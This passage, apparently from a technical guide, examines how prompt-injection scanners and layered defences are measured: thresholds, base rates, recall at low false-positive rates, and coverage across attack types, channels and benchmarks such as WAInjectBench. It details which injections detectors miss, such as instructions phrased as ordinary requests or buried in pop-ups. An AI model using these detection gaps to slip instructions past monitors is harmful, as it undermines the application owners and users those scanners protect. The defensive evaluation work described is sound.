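Out of 1,000 attacks, the classifier catches 900 and misses 100. If the rules and the classifier make independent errors, the rules catch 14% of those 100, so the combination catches 914, or 91.4%, and the false-positive rate rises to about 1.1%. If the classifier already catches everything the rules catch, recall stays at 90%, while the false-positive rate may still rise. In the best case, the rules catch all 100 attacks that the classifier missed, and recall reaches 100%. The classifier and the rules could have the same separate scores in all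 three cases, so a tester would have to run the rules on the attacks the classifier missed to find out which case applies.

Adding rules will probably gain less than in the independent case, because the two methods may be weak on the same attacks. Both easily catch attacks that openly tell the model to disregard its instructions. Munirathinam, who develops the open-source scanner prompt-shield, ran its rules on 8,276 attacks from three outside benchmarks. On average, the rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly override instructions and 99% of those that steal data, but only about 37% of hidden instructions that read like ordinary requests. That last group resembles the attacks that Prompt Guard 2 scored near zero in Biswas's test.

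Two layers can even be the same classifier under different names. LLM Guard's prompt injection scanner can run ProtectAI's DeBERTa model, and the test of LLM Guard in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) used that model. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that two released scanners, Injec-Guard and PIGuard, gave the same scores on every input tested, so running both would take more compute than running one and catch no more attacks.

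The team in the example could also raise recall by lowering the classifier's threshold until it, too, flags 1.1% of harmless texts. If that catches more than 14 additional attacks per thousand, the rules are not worth adding for recall, though they may still be useful because people can read and repair them quickly.

Some systems let the layers work differently. If an application blocks only texts that both layers flag, the example gives a recall of 12.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.001%, assuming independence. That only makes sense where a false alarm is extremely costly. A more common arrangement is a cascade, in which a fast layer handles the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a slow layer. If the fast layer takes time $t_1$ and passes on a share $q$ of texts to a layer that takes $t_2$, the average time is

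$$\bar{t} = t_1 + q\,t_2$$

The saving depends on keeping $q$ small. But a cascade can correct only the errors it passes on, and it would not pass on a missed attack with a score of 0.003, because that score does not look uncertain. Rules that only block inputs save little time, because almost all real traffic is harmless and still has to go through the next layer.

### What counted as a block in CASCADE

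CASCADE shows that it can be hard to tell what a layered system achieved. Each text goes to both a rule module and a semantic stage. The semantic stage converts the text into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and compares them with the numbers for 565 reference texts. A policy stage then combines the two results and allows the text, refers it to a person, or denies it. In one configuration, a local Llama 3 model also reviews some of the referrals.

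The recall of a system with three outcomes depends on whether a referral counts as catching an attack. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş calculated the results both ways, using the same 5,000 texts on which they had tested the rule engine alone.

| | Texts referred to a person | Recall and false-positive rate, counting referrals | Recall and false-positive rate, counting only denials |
|---|---|---|---|
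| Without Llama 3 | 3,424 (68.5%) | 94.8% and 11.7% | 0.8% and 1.5% |
| With Llama 3 | 1,932 (38.6%) | 94.8% and 11.7% | 42.3% and 4.7% |

Without Llama 3, the same run can thus look like a strong scanner with many false alarms, assuming someone reads the referrals, or like one that stops almost nothing. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş argue that referring 68.5% of traffic would rule the system out for most deployments. That share is inflated because 70% of the test texts were attacks. Only 155 of the 1,521 harmless texts, about 10%, went to a person. The share referred in real traffic would be closer to that figure, though still a lot for people to read in a busy application.

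The 1.5% is also misleading, because it consists entirely of the output guard's 23 false alarms and doesn't measure the layers meant to detect attacks. The system's ordinary denial threshold worked only during the first 48 requests, because a calibration component supplied different values while warming up. As a result, CASCADE denied twelve attack texts early in the run but only referred identical copies later. Shuffling the texts could have changed the denials.

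The Llama 3 review did not change the results that count referrals. It examined 1,628 texts and turned 1,492 referrals into denials, of which 1,443 were attacks and 49 were harmless. It also classified 90 referred texts as not malicious, but the policy stage let none of them through. If it had, the system would have had 57 fewer false alarms and 33 more misses. The review did shorten the queue, but it slowed CASCADE from about 84 requests per second to 1.2. The average request took 0.83 seconds because a third of the traffic went through the review, which took about 2.5 seconds per text. If the review had handled 5% of the traffic, the average would have been about 0.15 seconds.

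The records also show that the other stages of CASCADE remove some of the rule module's detections as well as adding their own. By itself, the rule module would have flagged 2,906 attacks and 801 harmless texts. The other stages dropped 77 of those attacks and found 468 others. They also cleared 750 of the false alarms and added 127 new ones. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş conclude that these stages mainly filter the output of an oversensitive set of rules.

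The paper's own results suggest that the other stages mostly corrected the rule module's mistake on one piece of boilerplate. The rule module flagged all 747 harmless texts placed in a simulated tool call, while the full system flagged only 24. Those texts account for 723 of the 750 false alarms that were cleared. On the 774 harmless texts without the boilerplate, the other stages increased false alarms from 54 to 154.

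The most useful comparison is therefore on the 1,255 distinct texts without any such frame. On these, the rules caught about 43% of the attacks and flagged 6% of the harmless texts, while the full system without Llama 3 caught 86% and flagged 21%, counting referrals. Comparing meaning found many attacks that the rules missed but more than tripled the false alarms. The 86% is probably too high, because almost three quarters of the distinct reference texts also appeared word for word in the test data. Among the attacks without a frame, the system caught 92% of those in its reference set and 83% of the others.

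Other layered systems have had the same problem. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş cite a defence by Jamshidi and colleagues that, with all its layers in use, raised the false-positive rate to 21.6% and reduced the share of tasks the protected application completed from 93.5% to 78.4%.

### What further techniques added to prompt-shield

Munirathinam started with prompt-shield's 26 rule-based detectors and added new techniques one at a time. Munirathinam switched off the tool's DeBERTa classifier for these runs, so the results show what the new techniques add to rules, but not what rules would add to a good classifier.

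One addition borrows a method biologists use to find related DNA or protein sequences. It compares a text with 187 stored attack phrases and looks for the best partial match, allowing for synonyms and extra words. An exact word adds 3 points, a listed synonym adds 2, and a mismatch or an extra word subtracts 1. If the stored phrase were "close the window", the text "shut the small window" would score 2 + 3 − 1 + 3 = 7 points, compared with 9 for an exact copy. A regular expression for the stored phrase would not match this text.

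| Dataset | Attacks caught by rules | With alignment added | Harmless texts flagged by rules | With alignment added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| NotInject | no attacks | no attacks | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | no harmless texts | no harmless texts |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 11 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
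| AgentHarm | 44 of 176 | 44 of 176 | 56 of 176 | 56 of 176 |
| Munirathinam's synthetic set | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The technique made a large gain on deepset, which contains many paraphrased attacks, and none of that dataset's 56 harmless texts triggered a false alarm. It raised more false alarms on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with words typical of attacks. Across the five public datasets, it caught 16 more attacks and raised 13 more false alarms, so a test on deepset alone would have made it look much better.

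The second addition looks for a change of author. It moves a window of 50 tokens through a document and compares nine features of style, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters, between neighbouring windows. An injected paragraph may stand out because a different person wrote it. The technique needs at least 100 tokens, and it changed nothing on the five public datasets, which consist mostly of shorter texts. On the synthetic set, it raised the number of attacks caught from 24 to 30. The alignment technique had caught the same six extra attacks, so either technique made the other redundant on that set.

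Munirathinam built the synthetic set knowing what both techniques measure. He later wrote a fairer test of 50 business documents, 30 of which contained injections in the same tone as the surrounding text. The style technique alone caught none of the 30 and flagged two of the 20 clean documents. The full system, still without the classifier, caught 22 attacks and flagged two clean documents. Munirathinam presents this as support for combining techniques, because the others kept working when one failed. But the system's two false alarms were apparently the same two that the style technique raised alone. If so, removing that technique would have eliminated both false alarms, and the system would still have caught all 22 attacks. Munirathinam also didn't run the rules alone on this test, so the results don't show how much the alignment technique contributed.

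A third addition uses the sender's history. If one source repeatedly sends texts that score just below the threshold, the scanner temporarily lowers the threshold for that source. In Munirathinam's demonstration, the normal threshold was 0.7. After ten texts that scored 0.65, the scanner blocked an eleventh from the same source that scored 0.63, while a text with the same score from another source still passed. This could plausibly add something that rules and classifiers both lack, because its errors depend on a sender's history and not on wording. But the demonstration shows only that the code works as designed. Measuring the benefit would require records of real users over time, including people whose ordinary work keeps producing suspicious-looking text.

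## Thresholds, rare attacks and the meaning of an error rate

A learned scanner's recall and false-positive rate both depend on its threshold. Changing the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, or does the opposite, while the scanner itself stays the same. A published error rate means little unless the reader knows the threshold and roughly how rare attacks are in the application's traffic.

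### Moving the threshold

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) tested the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard on about 24,000 texts and reported its results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

Someone who saw only the first and last rows, without the thresholds, might take them for two products, one more sensitive and one more cautious. Reducing false alarms can also mean missing many more attacks than it does here. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the scanner PIGuard at its default threshold caught about 74% of the injections in tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, and flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. With the threshold raised until it flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs, PIGuard caught 2% of the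 injections.

Testers use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to show all these trade-offs at once. Suppose a scanner gives four attacks scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four harmless texts scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.75, it catches two attacks and raises no false alarms. At 0.5 it catches three attacks and flags one harmless text, and at 0.25 it catches all four and flags two. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold. In this example, it passes through 50% recall at a 0% false-positive rate, 75% at 25% and 100% at 50%. Every ROC curve starts at 0% on both axes, where the scanner flags nothing, and ends at 100% on both, where it flags everything.

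The area under this curve (AUC), called AUROC in Gupta and Tembey's experiment, is the chance that an attack scores higher than a harmless text. In the example, the attack scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.81. Researchers like AUC because it doesn't depend on a threshold. But an application needs a threshold, so it runs at a single point on the curve, and most of the other points may be useless to it because attacks are rare.

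### A hundred attacks in 100,000 requests

If an application receives 100,000 requests a day and 100 of them are attacks, a scanner with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 90 attacks. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are real, so its precision is about 8%. The table compares this result with the one for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

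| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 90 | 90 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 100 |
| Precision | 8% | 47% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the traffic consists of attacks (the base rate), and the scanner has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Improving recall barely raises precision here. If the scanner caught all 100 attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, its precision would rise only to 9%. For 90% of its alarms to be real attacks at 90% recall, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

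The same scanner would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, where its precision would be 99%. Accuracy, the share of all texts that the scanner judges correctly, is just as misleading. The scanner's accuracy in the application is 99.0%, but a scanner that never flags anything would score 99.9%.

Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. He imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions of ten records each, so only 20 records in a million belong to an attack. A detector that catches all 20 still needs a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 70% recall at the same false-positive rate, the share is 58%. Axelsson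 expected security officers to start ignoring alarms if most of them were false.

Axelsson admitted that his frequencies were assumptions, and the hundred attacks in the example above are an assumption too. The scanner with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 48% if there were 1,000 attacks a day, and below 1% if there were ten.

How much low precision matters depends on what happens to a flagged text. Axelsson's security officer has to investigate each alarm, so precision determines how much of that work is wasted. If a scanner blocks texts automatically, nobody reads the alarms, and users care mainly about the false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, 1% of their harmless requests fail, however many attacks arrive.

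A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts will flag more than 1% of harmless requests if it checks several texts per request. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI's first classifier flagged 3.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, but 12.4% of the tasks included at least one flagged output. Splitting long documents has the same effect. In an extreme case from *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a 2,000-word document is split into 402 windows, so a false positive rate of 1% per window becomes 98% per document if the errors are independent. Keeping the document rate at 1% would require about 0.0025% per window. A false positive rate is therefore incomplete unless the tester says whether it is per window, document or request.

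### What AUC and F1 leave out

Since only low false-positive rates are usable when attacks are rare, testers need a measure for that part of the ROC curve. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the usual choice. The tester decides what share $\alpha$ of harmless texts the application can afford to flag, finds the lowest threshold $t_\alpha$ at which the scanner flags no more than that share, and counts the attacks above it:

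$$R(\alpha) = \frac{\text{attacks with a score above } t_\alpha}{\text{all attacks}}$$

PIGuard's 2% on AgentDojo is its recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

AUC barely reflects this figure because it averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and the range below 1% makes up only a hundredth of that average. A scanner that caught no attacks at false-positive rates up to 1% and all attacks at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.99, but would be useless to the application in the example.

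Jacob and colleagues trained scanners of several sizes on the same data and found that models with similar AUCs can differ widely in recall at a low false-positive rate. At a 1% false-positive rate, a small model with an AUC of 0.942 caught 7.6% of attacks, while another with an AUC of 0.960 caught 67.3%. A higher AUC did not always mean higher recall. The larger of two versions of Google's FLAN-T5 model had the higher AUC (0.985 against 0.971) but caught fewer attacks at the 1% rate (55.6% against 70.7%). At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the larger version caught more.

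F1 has a different weakness, which Gakh's attack-heavy test also showed, in that it changes with the proportion of attacks among the texts. The scanner with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.94 on equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, but only 0.15 on the 100,000 requests. Shire and Kim trained a DeBERTa scanner that reached an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data but flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts. If one request in a thousand were an attack, the scanner's precision would be at most 7.5%, even if it caught every attack.

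F1 can also stay almost the same when the threshold changes a lot. Shire and Kim trained their DeBERTa scanner five times with different random seeds and each time chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, but the F1 scores were close.

The scanner with the highest F1 may not catch the most attacks at a low false-positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless texts. On a test set of harmful prompts and ordinary instructions, a DeBERTa scanner had the highest macro-F1, 0.753. A scanner that combined another encoder, RoBERTa, with a score from written rules reached 0.750. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the combined scanner caught 46% of the attacks and the DeBERTa scanner caught 34%.

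### PromptShield

Jacob and colleagues built their benchmark, PromptShield (a different project from Munirathinam's prompt-shield), around this problem. They had in mind both a developer who scans the traffic of a single application and a model provider that scans everything its customers send, including vast amounts of ordinary chat. The provider has the harder task, because even a tiny false-positive rate on chat affects many people.

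The benchmark therefore combines chat messages with application requests, which join a developer's prompt and outside data in one text. Jacob and colleagues count all the chat as harmless, reasoning that users are unlikely to attack themselves, and they removed toxic messages from the evaluation chats. Their results concern instructions hidden in data, so they are not a reliable guide for a team worried about jailbreaks.

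Jacob and colleagues trained their own scanner by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 texts. The training and evaluation texts come from different datasets. The attacks in both sets use the same four basic techniques but introduce the injected instruction with different phrases. The researchers also checked, as far as they could, that three of the rival scanners had not been trained on the evaluation data. The table gives the recall of five scanners at four false-positive rates.

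| Scanner | AUC | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | no usable threshold |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | no usable threshold |

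"No usable threshold" means the scanner could meet the target only by flagging nothing. This can happen when several harmless texts share the highest score, because any threshold that flags one of them flags them all.

Prompt Guard has a better AUC than InjecGuard but lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which Jacob and colleagues cite to argue that AUC is a poor guide. But the order reverses at 0.1% and again at 0.05%, so the claim "better at low false-positive rates" is too vague without a specific rate. Meta had reported 71% recall for Prompt Guard at a 1% false-positive rate on its own test data.

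Even the best scanner in the table would raise many false alarms or miss many attacks in the 100,000 requests. At a 1% false-positive rate it would catch 95 attacks and raise 999 false alarms. At 0.1% it would catch 65 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. At 0.05% about half its alarms would be real, but it would miss more than half of the attacks.

Even these figures are probably optimistic. Jacob and colleagues set each threshold on the evaluation data, and acknowledge that they should have used the validation data. They treated the rival scanners the same way, so this should not favour their own, but it does benefit from attack techniques that its training data shares with the test. At a 1% false-positive rate, their DeBERTa version caught twice as many attacks as InjecGuard, which uses the same type and size of encoder. They attribute the gain to careful selection of training data,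 but the result doesn't show how much comes from better data in general and how much from data that resembles the test.

The results at the strictest setting are also less stable. With 5,000 training texts instead of 20,000, the Llama scanner's recall was lower at a 1% false-positive rate (89.6% compared with 94.8%) but slightly higher at 0.05% (50.7% compared with 47.5%). Jacob and colleagues noticed that the choice of validation texts also changed the results at extremely low false-positive rates.

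Jacob and colleagues also trained a version on data without chat and set both versions' thresholds on application requests. At a false-positive rate of 0.05% on those requests, the version trained without chat caught 70.9% of the attacks and the full version caught 53.7%. On chat, the version trained without it flagged 0.32% of messages and the full version flagged 0.06%. They call the loss of recall modest, but a developer with no chat traffic who used the full version would miss about 17 more attacks in every hundred without benefiting from its lower flag rate on chat.

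Later researchers have been readier to accept PromptShield's argument for low false-positive rates than to adopt its strict limits. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), which proposes a defence that doesn't rely on detection, repeats that scanners need an extremely low false-positive rate and adds that many still fall short. *Passing the Test You Trained On* credits PromptShield with the argument and compares scanners at a 1% false-positive rate. On AgentDojo, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 9.5% of injections at that rate, close to the 12.8% in PromptShield, while the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% and the best scanner caught 82.2%. Released scanners therefore no longer all have low recall at 1%, though the comparison did not include the PromptShield scanner. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports recall at looser limits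 of 5% and 10% as well as at 1%, and *Defusing Explosive Prompts* reports it at 5%.

Many test sets are too small for a stricter limit on false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* had 585 harmless outputs in its main AgentDojo test, so a limit of 0.1% would allow less than one false alarm.

### How many texts a test needs

Suppose a scanner catches all 300 attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is $m$ and the attacks are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-m)^{300}$, which is about 5% when $m$ is 1%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If a scanner makes no errors on $n$ texts, the upper limit on its error rate at the same confidence level is roughly $3/n$.

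The same limit applies to false alarms, where it matters more. A test with no false alarms on 300 harmless texts is compatible with a false-positive rate of 1%. In the worked example, this test could not distinguish a scanner with 8% precision from one with 47%. To support a claim of 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms, and more if any occur.

Published tests are often smaller. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use websites, has only 84 attacks in one of its categories. A recall of 61% on these attacks has a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 71%. *PVDetector* (2026) used only 100 harmless queries to set the thresholds of several scanners so that each flagged at most 1% of them. One false alarm in 100 queries is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

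*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* had only 40 harmless prompts in one test set, so a false-positive rate of 1% allowed no false alarms. One combined scanner had an AUC of 0.91 on this set but detected none of the attacks at that rate. A single harmless prompt that scored at least as high as every attack is enough to produce this result, so it is not strong evidence that the AUC is misleading.

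These calculations treat every text as an independent draw, but test sets often contain near-copies. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a scanner called Horizon-Labs caught all 584 injected outputs in a second agent benchmark, τ-bench. If those were 584 independent attacks, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 0.5%. But the outputs contained only 62 different attack instructions, each used several times. If the scanner either catches every copy of an instruction or misses every copy, the limit is nearer 5%.

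The limit also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If all 300 attacks are in English and a real attacker writes in Korean, the owner can't apply the 1% to that attack, even after adding another 3,000 English attacks to the test.

### Comparing scanners at the same false-positive rate

Fomin tested two released classifiers on his collection of datasets. The one from the company deepset caught 99.8% of the attacks, but it also flagged 82.4% of the harmless texts. The second version of ProtectAI's classifier flagged only 4.2% of the harmless texts, but it caught only 8% of the indirect injections. A program that flagged 82.4% of all texts at random would catch 82.4% of the attacks, which means that much of deepset's recall comes from flagging almost everything.

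Testers can compare the two scanners more fairly by setting both to the same false-positive rate on the same harmless texts and then measuring their recall on the same attacks. If one scanner gives only a yes or no, as most rule sets do, the tester can measure its false-positive rate and adjust the other scanner to match. If neither has an adjustable threshold, the tester can choose a scanner from these results alone only if it is at least as good as the other on both measures. Otherwise, the choice depends on how the application's owner weighs missed attacks against false alarms.

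Tuning the threshold separately on each test set can also make a scanner look more accurate than it would be in use. A scanner might give harmless emails scores below 0.2 and attacks in emails scores above 0.3, but give harmless technical documents scores of up to 0.7 and attacks in documents scores above 0.8. With a threshold of 0.25 for emails and 0.75 for documents, it makes no errors. If the application uses one threshold for both, 0.25 flags many harmless documents and 0.75 misses many attacks in emails. The scanner can match its test results only if the application knows which kind of text it is scanning and can switch thresholds.

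Measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate usually involves choosing the threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that, at a 1% false-positive rate, Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo, 100% on τ-bench and 37.7% on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks in emails, tables and code. Each figure has its own threshold, chosen in this way. The paper notes that this favours the scanners, because a team has to choose its threshold in advance, and that threshold may give a different false-positive rate on new data.

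Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, criticise both tuning thresholds separately for each dataset and leaving them undisclosed. They work for Constellation Network and test its scanner, Gate, on 16 public datasets. Their main result uses one threshold for all 16, chosen to give the best F1 with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. They write in one passage that they chose it on validation data, but in another they describe a search over the same predictions they later scored. Their F1 scores should be compared with a baseline of 84.4%, which a scanner would get by flagging every text, because almost three quarters of the texts are attacks.

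To compare Gate with rival products, Goehausen and Sousa adjust Gate's threshold on each dataset so that its false-positive rate matches the rival's published rate. This makes the rates equal but brings back separate tuning, and they acknowledge that it slightly overstates Gate's results. They also didn't run the rival products themselves. For three datasets, the company Lakera had published its scanner's results without a false-positive rate, so Goehausen and Sousa assumed 1%. If Lakera's scanner really flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, Gate would be allowed ten times as many false alarms, and if it flagged 5%, Gate would be at a disadvantage.

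## How coverage is measured, and how attack-testing tools miscount

Recall applies only to the kinds of attack in the test, so testers also need to know the test's coverage, the range of attack types, languages, formats and data channels it exercised. To measure coverage, they need a list of what could go wrong, because otherwise they can't tell which attacks are missing.

### A coverage table

For the recruiting assistant, a tester could make a table with attack types as rows and the channels, languages and formats the application accepts as columns. In this invented example, each cell gives the scanner's recall, with the number of attacks in brackets.

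| Attack type | Chat message, English, plain text | Chat message, Korean, plain text | CV, English, PDF | CV, Korean, PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open order to ignore earlier instructions | 97% (400) | 80% (20) | 90% (50) | not tested |
| Instruction worded as an ordinary request | 60% (100) | 40% (10) | 20% (30) | not tested |
| Jailbreak | 90% (300) | 70% (20) | not tested | not tested |

The scanner caught 803 of the 930 attacks, so its overall recall is 86%. But it caught only 20% of the polite requests hidden in CVs, the attack that should worry a recruiter most. With 30 attacks in that cell, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. This low score has little effect on overall recall because 800 of the 930 attacks are English chat messages. Giving the eight tested cells equal weight lowers the average to 68%, which is still far above 20%. Neither average includes the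 four empty cells, so the scanner might miss every Korean CV with an injection in it and both figures would stay the same.

Suppose the tester now adds 1,000 English chat messages that openly order the model to ignore its instructions, and the scanner again catches 97% of them. These messages roughly double the number of attacks in the test and raise overall recall to 92%, but they don't change the test's coverage.

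garak's stock of attacks was similarly lopsided in 2024. According to *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, 2,852 of its 3,947 prompts, or 72%, fell into one category, which exploits a model's biases about subjects such as ethnicity and religion. A team worried about prompt injection would have learned little from most of them.

No team can fill every cell in the coverage table, because ten attack types, five channels, six languages and four formats make 1,200 combinations, and testing each with 100 attacks would take 120,000 attacks. A team can drop the combinations its application never receives, but it should leave the other empty cells visible, since the scanner could catch none or all of the attacks in an untested cell. Harmless texts need a separate table, because the false-positive rate also varies by channel and language.

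### What the OWASP and MITRE lists supply

Most teams adapt the rows from an existing list, such as the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications or MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

OWASP (2026) published the current Top 10 in August. Prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The other seven, as listed by SC Media, are supply chain risks, poisoning of data or models, uncontrolled use of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and unsafe handling of the model's output. A run-time scanner can look for some of the ten, such as injections and leaked data, but it can't tell from a message whether someone poisoned the model's training data or gave an agent too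 many permissions. A claim that such a scanner "covers the OWASP Top 10" therefore can't be literally true.

The ranking is also a poor guide to how often attacks happen. OWASP says it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. But Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams fight injections hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if injections were rare or if victims seldom noticed them.

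ATLAS is more detailed. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for the September 2025 version. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, lists 16 tactics and 84 techniques for a later version, and Cunningham (2026), writing for MITRE in May, announced further additions. A claim to cover ATLAS therefore needs a version number. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. For example, "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Testers can use these grades to decide which rows to fill first.

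Both lists supply rows for a coverage table but hardly any columns, since neither is organised by language or file format. Neither sets a minimum number of attacks for an entry to count as tested. A tester can therefore tick "prompt injection" after sending one English chat message, although OWASP's entry is far broader. Invicti, another security company, describes the entry as including instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and injections stored in a model's memory, where they affect every later session. A general list also can't include risks specific to one application, such as a job candidate raising their own score.

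### Attacks on web agents, row by row

*WAInjectBench* fills in a table of this kind for web agents. It contains 991 malicious texts from five published attacks and 2,707 harmless texts of the same four kinds: comments and issue reports, emails and messages, image captions, and other text on web pages. Two people checked every malicious text for explicit instructions and labelled it as containing one only if they both agreed. They found explicit instructions in 601 texts. The other 390 are meant to mislead the agent without openly telling it to do anything.

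The researchers ran five text scanners, and two caught nothing. The other three were PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to check whether a text contains a malicious instruction; DataSentinel, a language model fine-tuned against a simulated attacker; and Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small classifier.

| Malicious text | Number | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (VPI attack), with instruction | 114 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
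| Web text (EIA attack), with instruction | 62 | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Comments and issues, with instruction | 84 | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Emails and messages, with instruction | 31 | 55% | 39% | 0% |
| Image captions, with instruction | 94 | 40% | 10% | 13% |
| Pop-ups, with instruction | 216 | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Image captions, without instruction | 204 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Web text (EIA attack), without instruction | 186 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
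| All | 991 | 28% | 18% | 9% |

PromptArmor's recall ranges from 0% to 96% across the rows, and its overall recall of 28% doesn't describe any of them. The overall figure mostly reflects how many texts the researchers took from each attack. If every row counted equally, the same verdicts would give an average recall of 43%.

Explicit instructions make a large difference to detection, even within a single attack. PromptArmor caught 92% of the EIA texts with an explicit instruction and none of those without one. All five scanners together caught only 17 of the 390 texts without an instruction. In another test, PromptArmor's recall on comments fell by about half when the comments no longer contained explicit instructions.

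Scanners can miss an attack even when it contains an explicit instruction. All 216 pop-up texts contain one, and the five scanners together caught three of them. The researchers attribute this to other text in the pop-ups that obscures the instruction. A team that knew only the main finding, that scanners need an explicit instruction, would expect much better results on pop-ups.

Some of the texts without an instruction may be impossible to recognise from the text alone. A false image caption can look like any other caption, and only someone who sees the picture can tell that it's wrong. A newer model than GPT-4o would have the same problem if it received only the caption.

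Good results on one attack didn't carry over to others either. A simple classifier trained on half of the malicious comments caught 90% of the other half but none of the texts from any other attack. Changing the thresholds wouldn't have helped the weak scanners much, because those with an adjustable threshold had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.61, barely better than chance.

The benchmark also has 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images, so detection can be compared across channels. GPT-4o detected 75% of the malicious pop-ups from screenshots of the page, while the text scanners had missed nearly all of them. It detected none of the 500 screenshots that an attacker had altered too subtly for a person to notice. Combining all five image scanners raised overall recall from 38% for GPT-4o alone to 50%, but it also raised the share of harmless screenshots flagged from 0.3% to 17%.

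### From an attack to a success rate

A team can test a whole application with a vulnerability scanner, which works in four steps. First, an attack generator supplies the prompts. Garak takes most of its prompts from a stored set. Giskard can instead have a language model write attacks based on a description of the application and a list of safety requirements. PyRIT, Microsoft's tool, can also hold a conversation, with an attacking model writing each message based on the previous reply.

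The vulnerability scanner then sends the prompts to the target and stores the responses. The target may be a bare model or an application, but the scanner may not test all of it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says PyRIT does not natively model an agent's state, permissions or use of tools. A team that tests an agent with PyRIT has to build tests for these itself or mark the cells as untested.

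In the third step, the evaluator judges each response. A static evaluator looks for words or patterns, much as a pattern-based scanner does, while other evaluators ask a language model. The last step is the report, which usually gives an attack success rate. If $E_i$ is 1 when the evaluator judges attempt $i$ a success and 0 when it doesn't, the rate over $N$ attempts is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i$$

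This is the share of attempts that the evaluator called successful, which may differ a lot from the share that were.

The attack success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attack works one time in ten and the tester tries it ten times, the chance of at least one success is 65%, assuming the tries are independent. One tester might report 10% and another 65% for the same model. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, from the maker of another testing tool, estimates that how testers count attempts, judge success and choose prompts can shift the rate by 50 percentage points or more.

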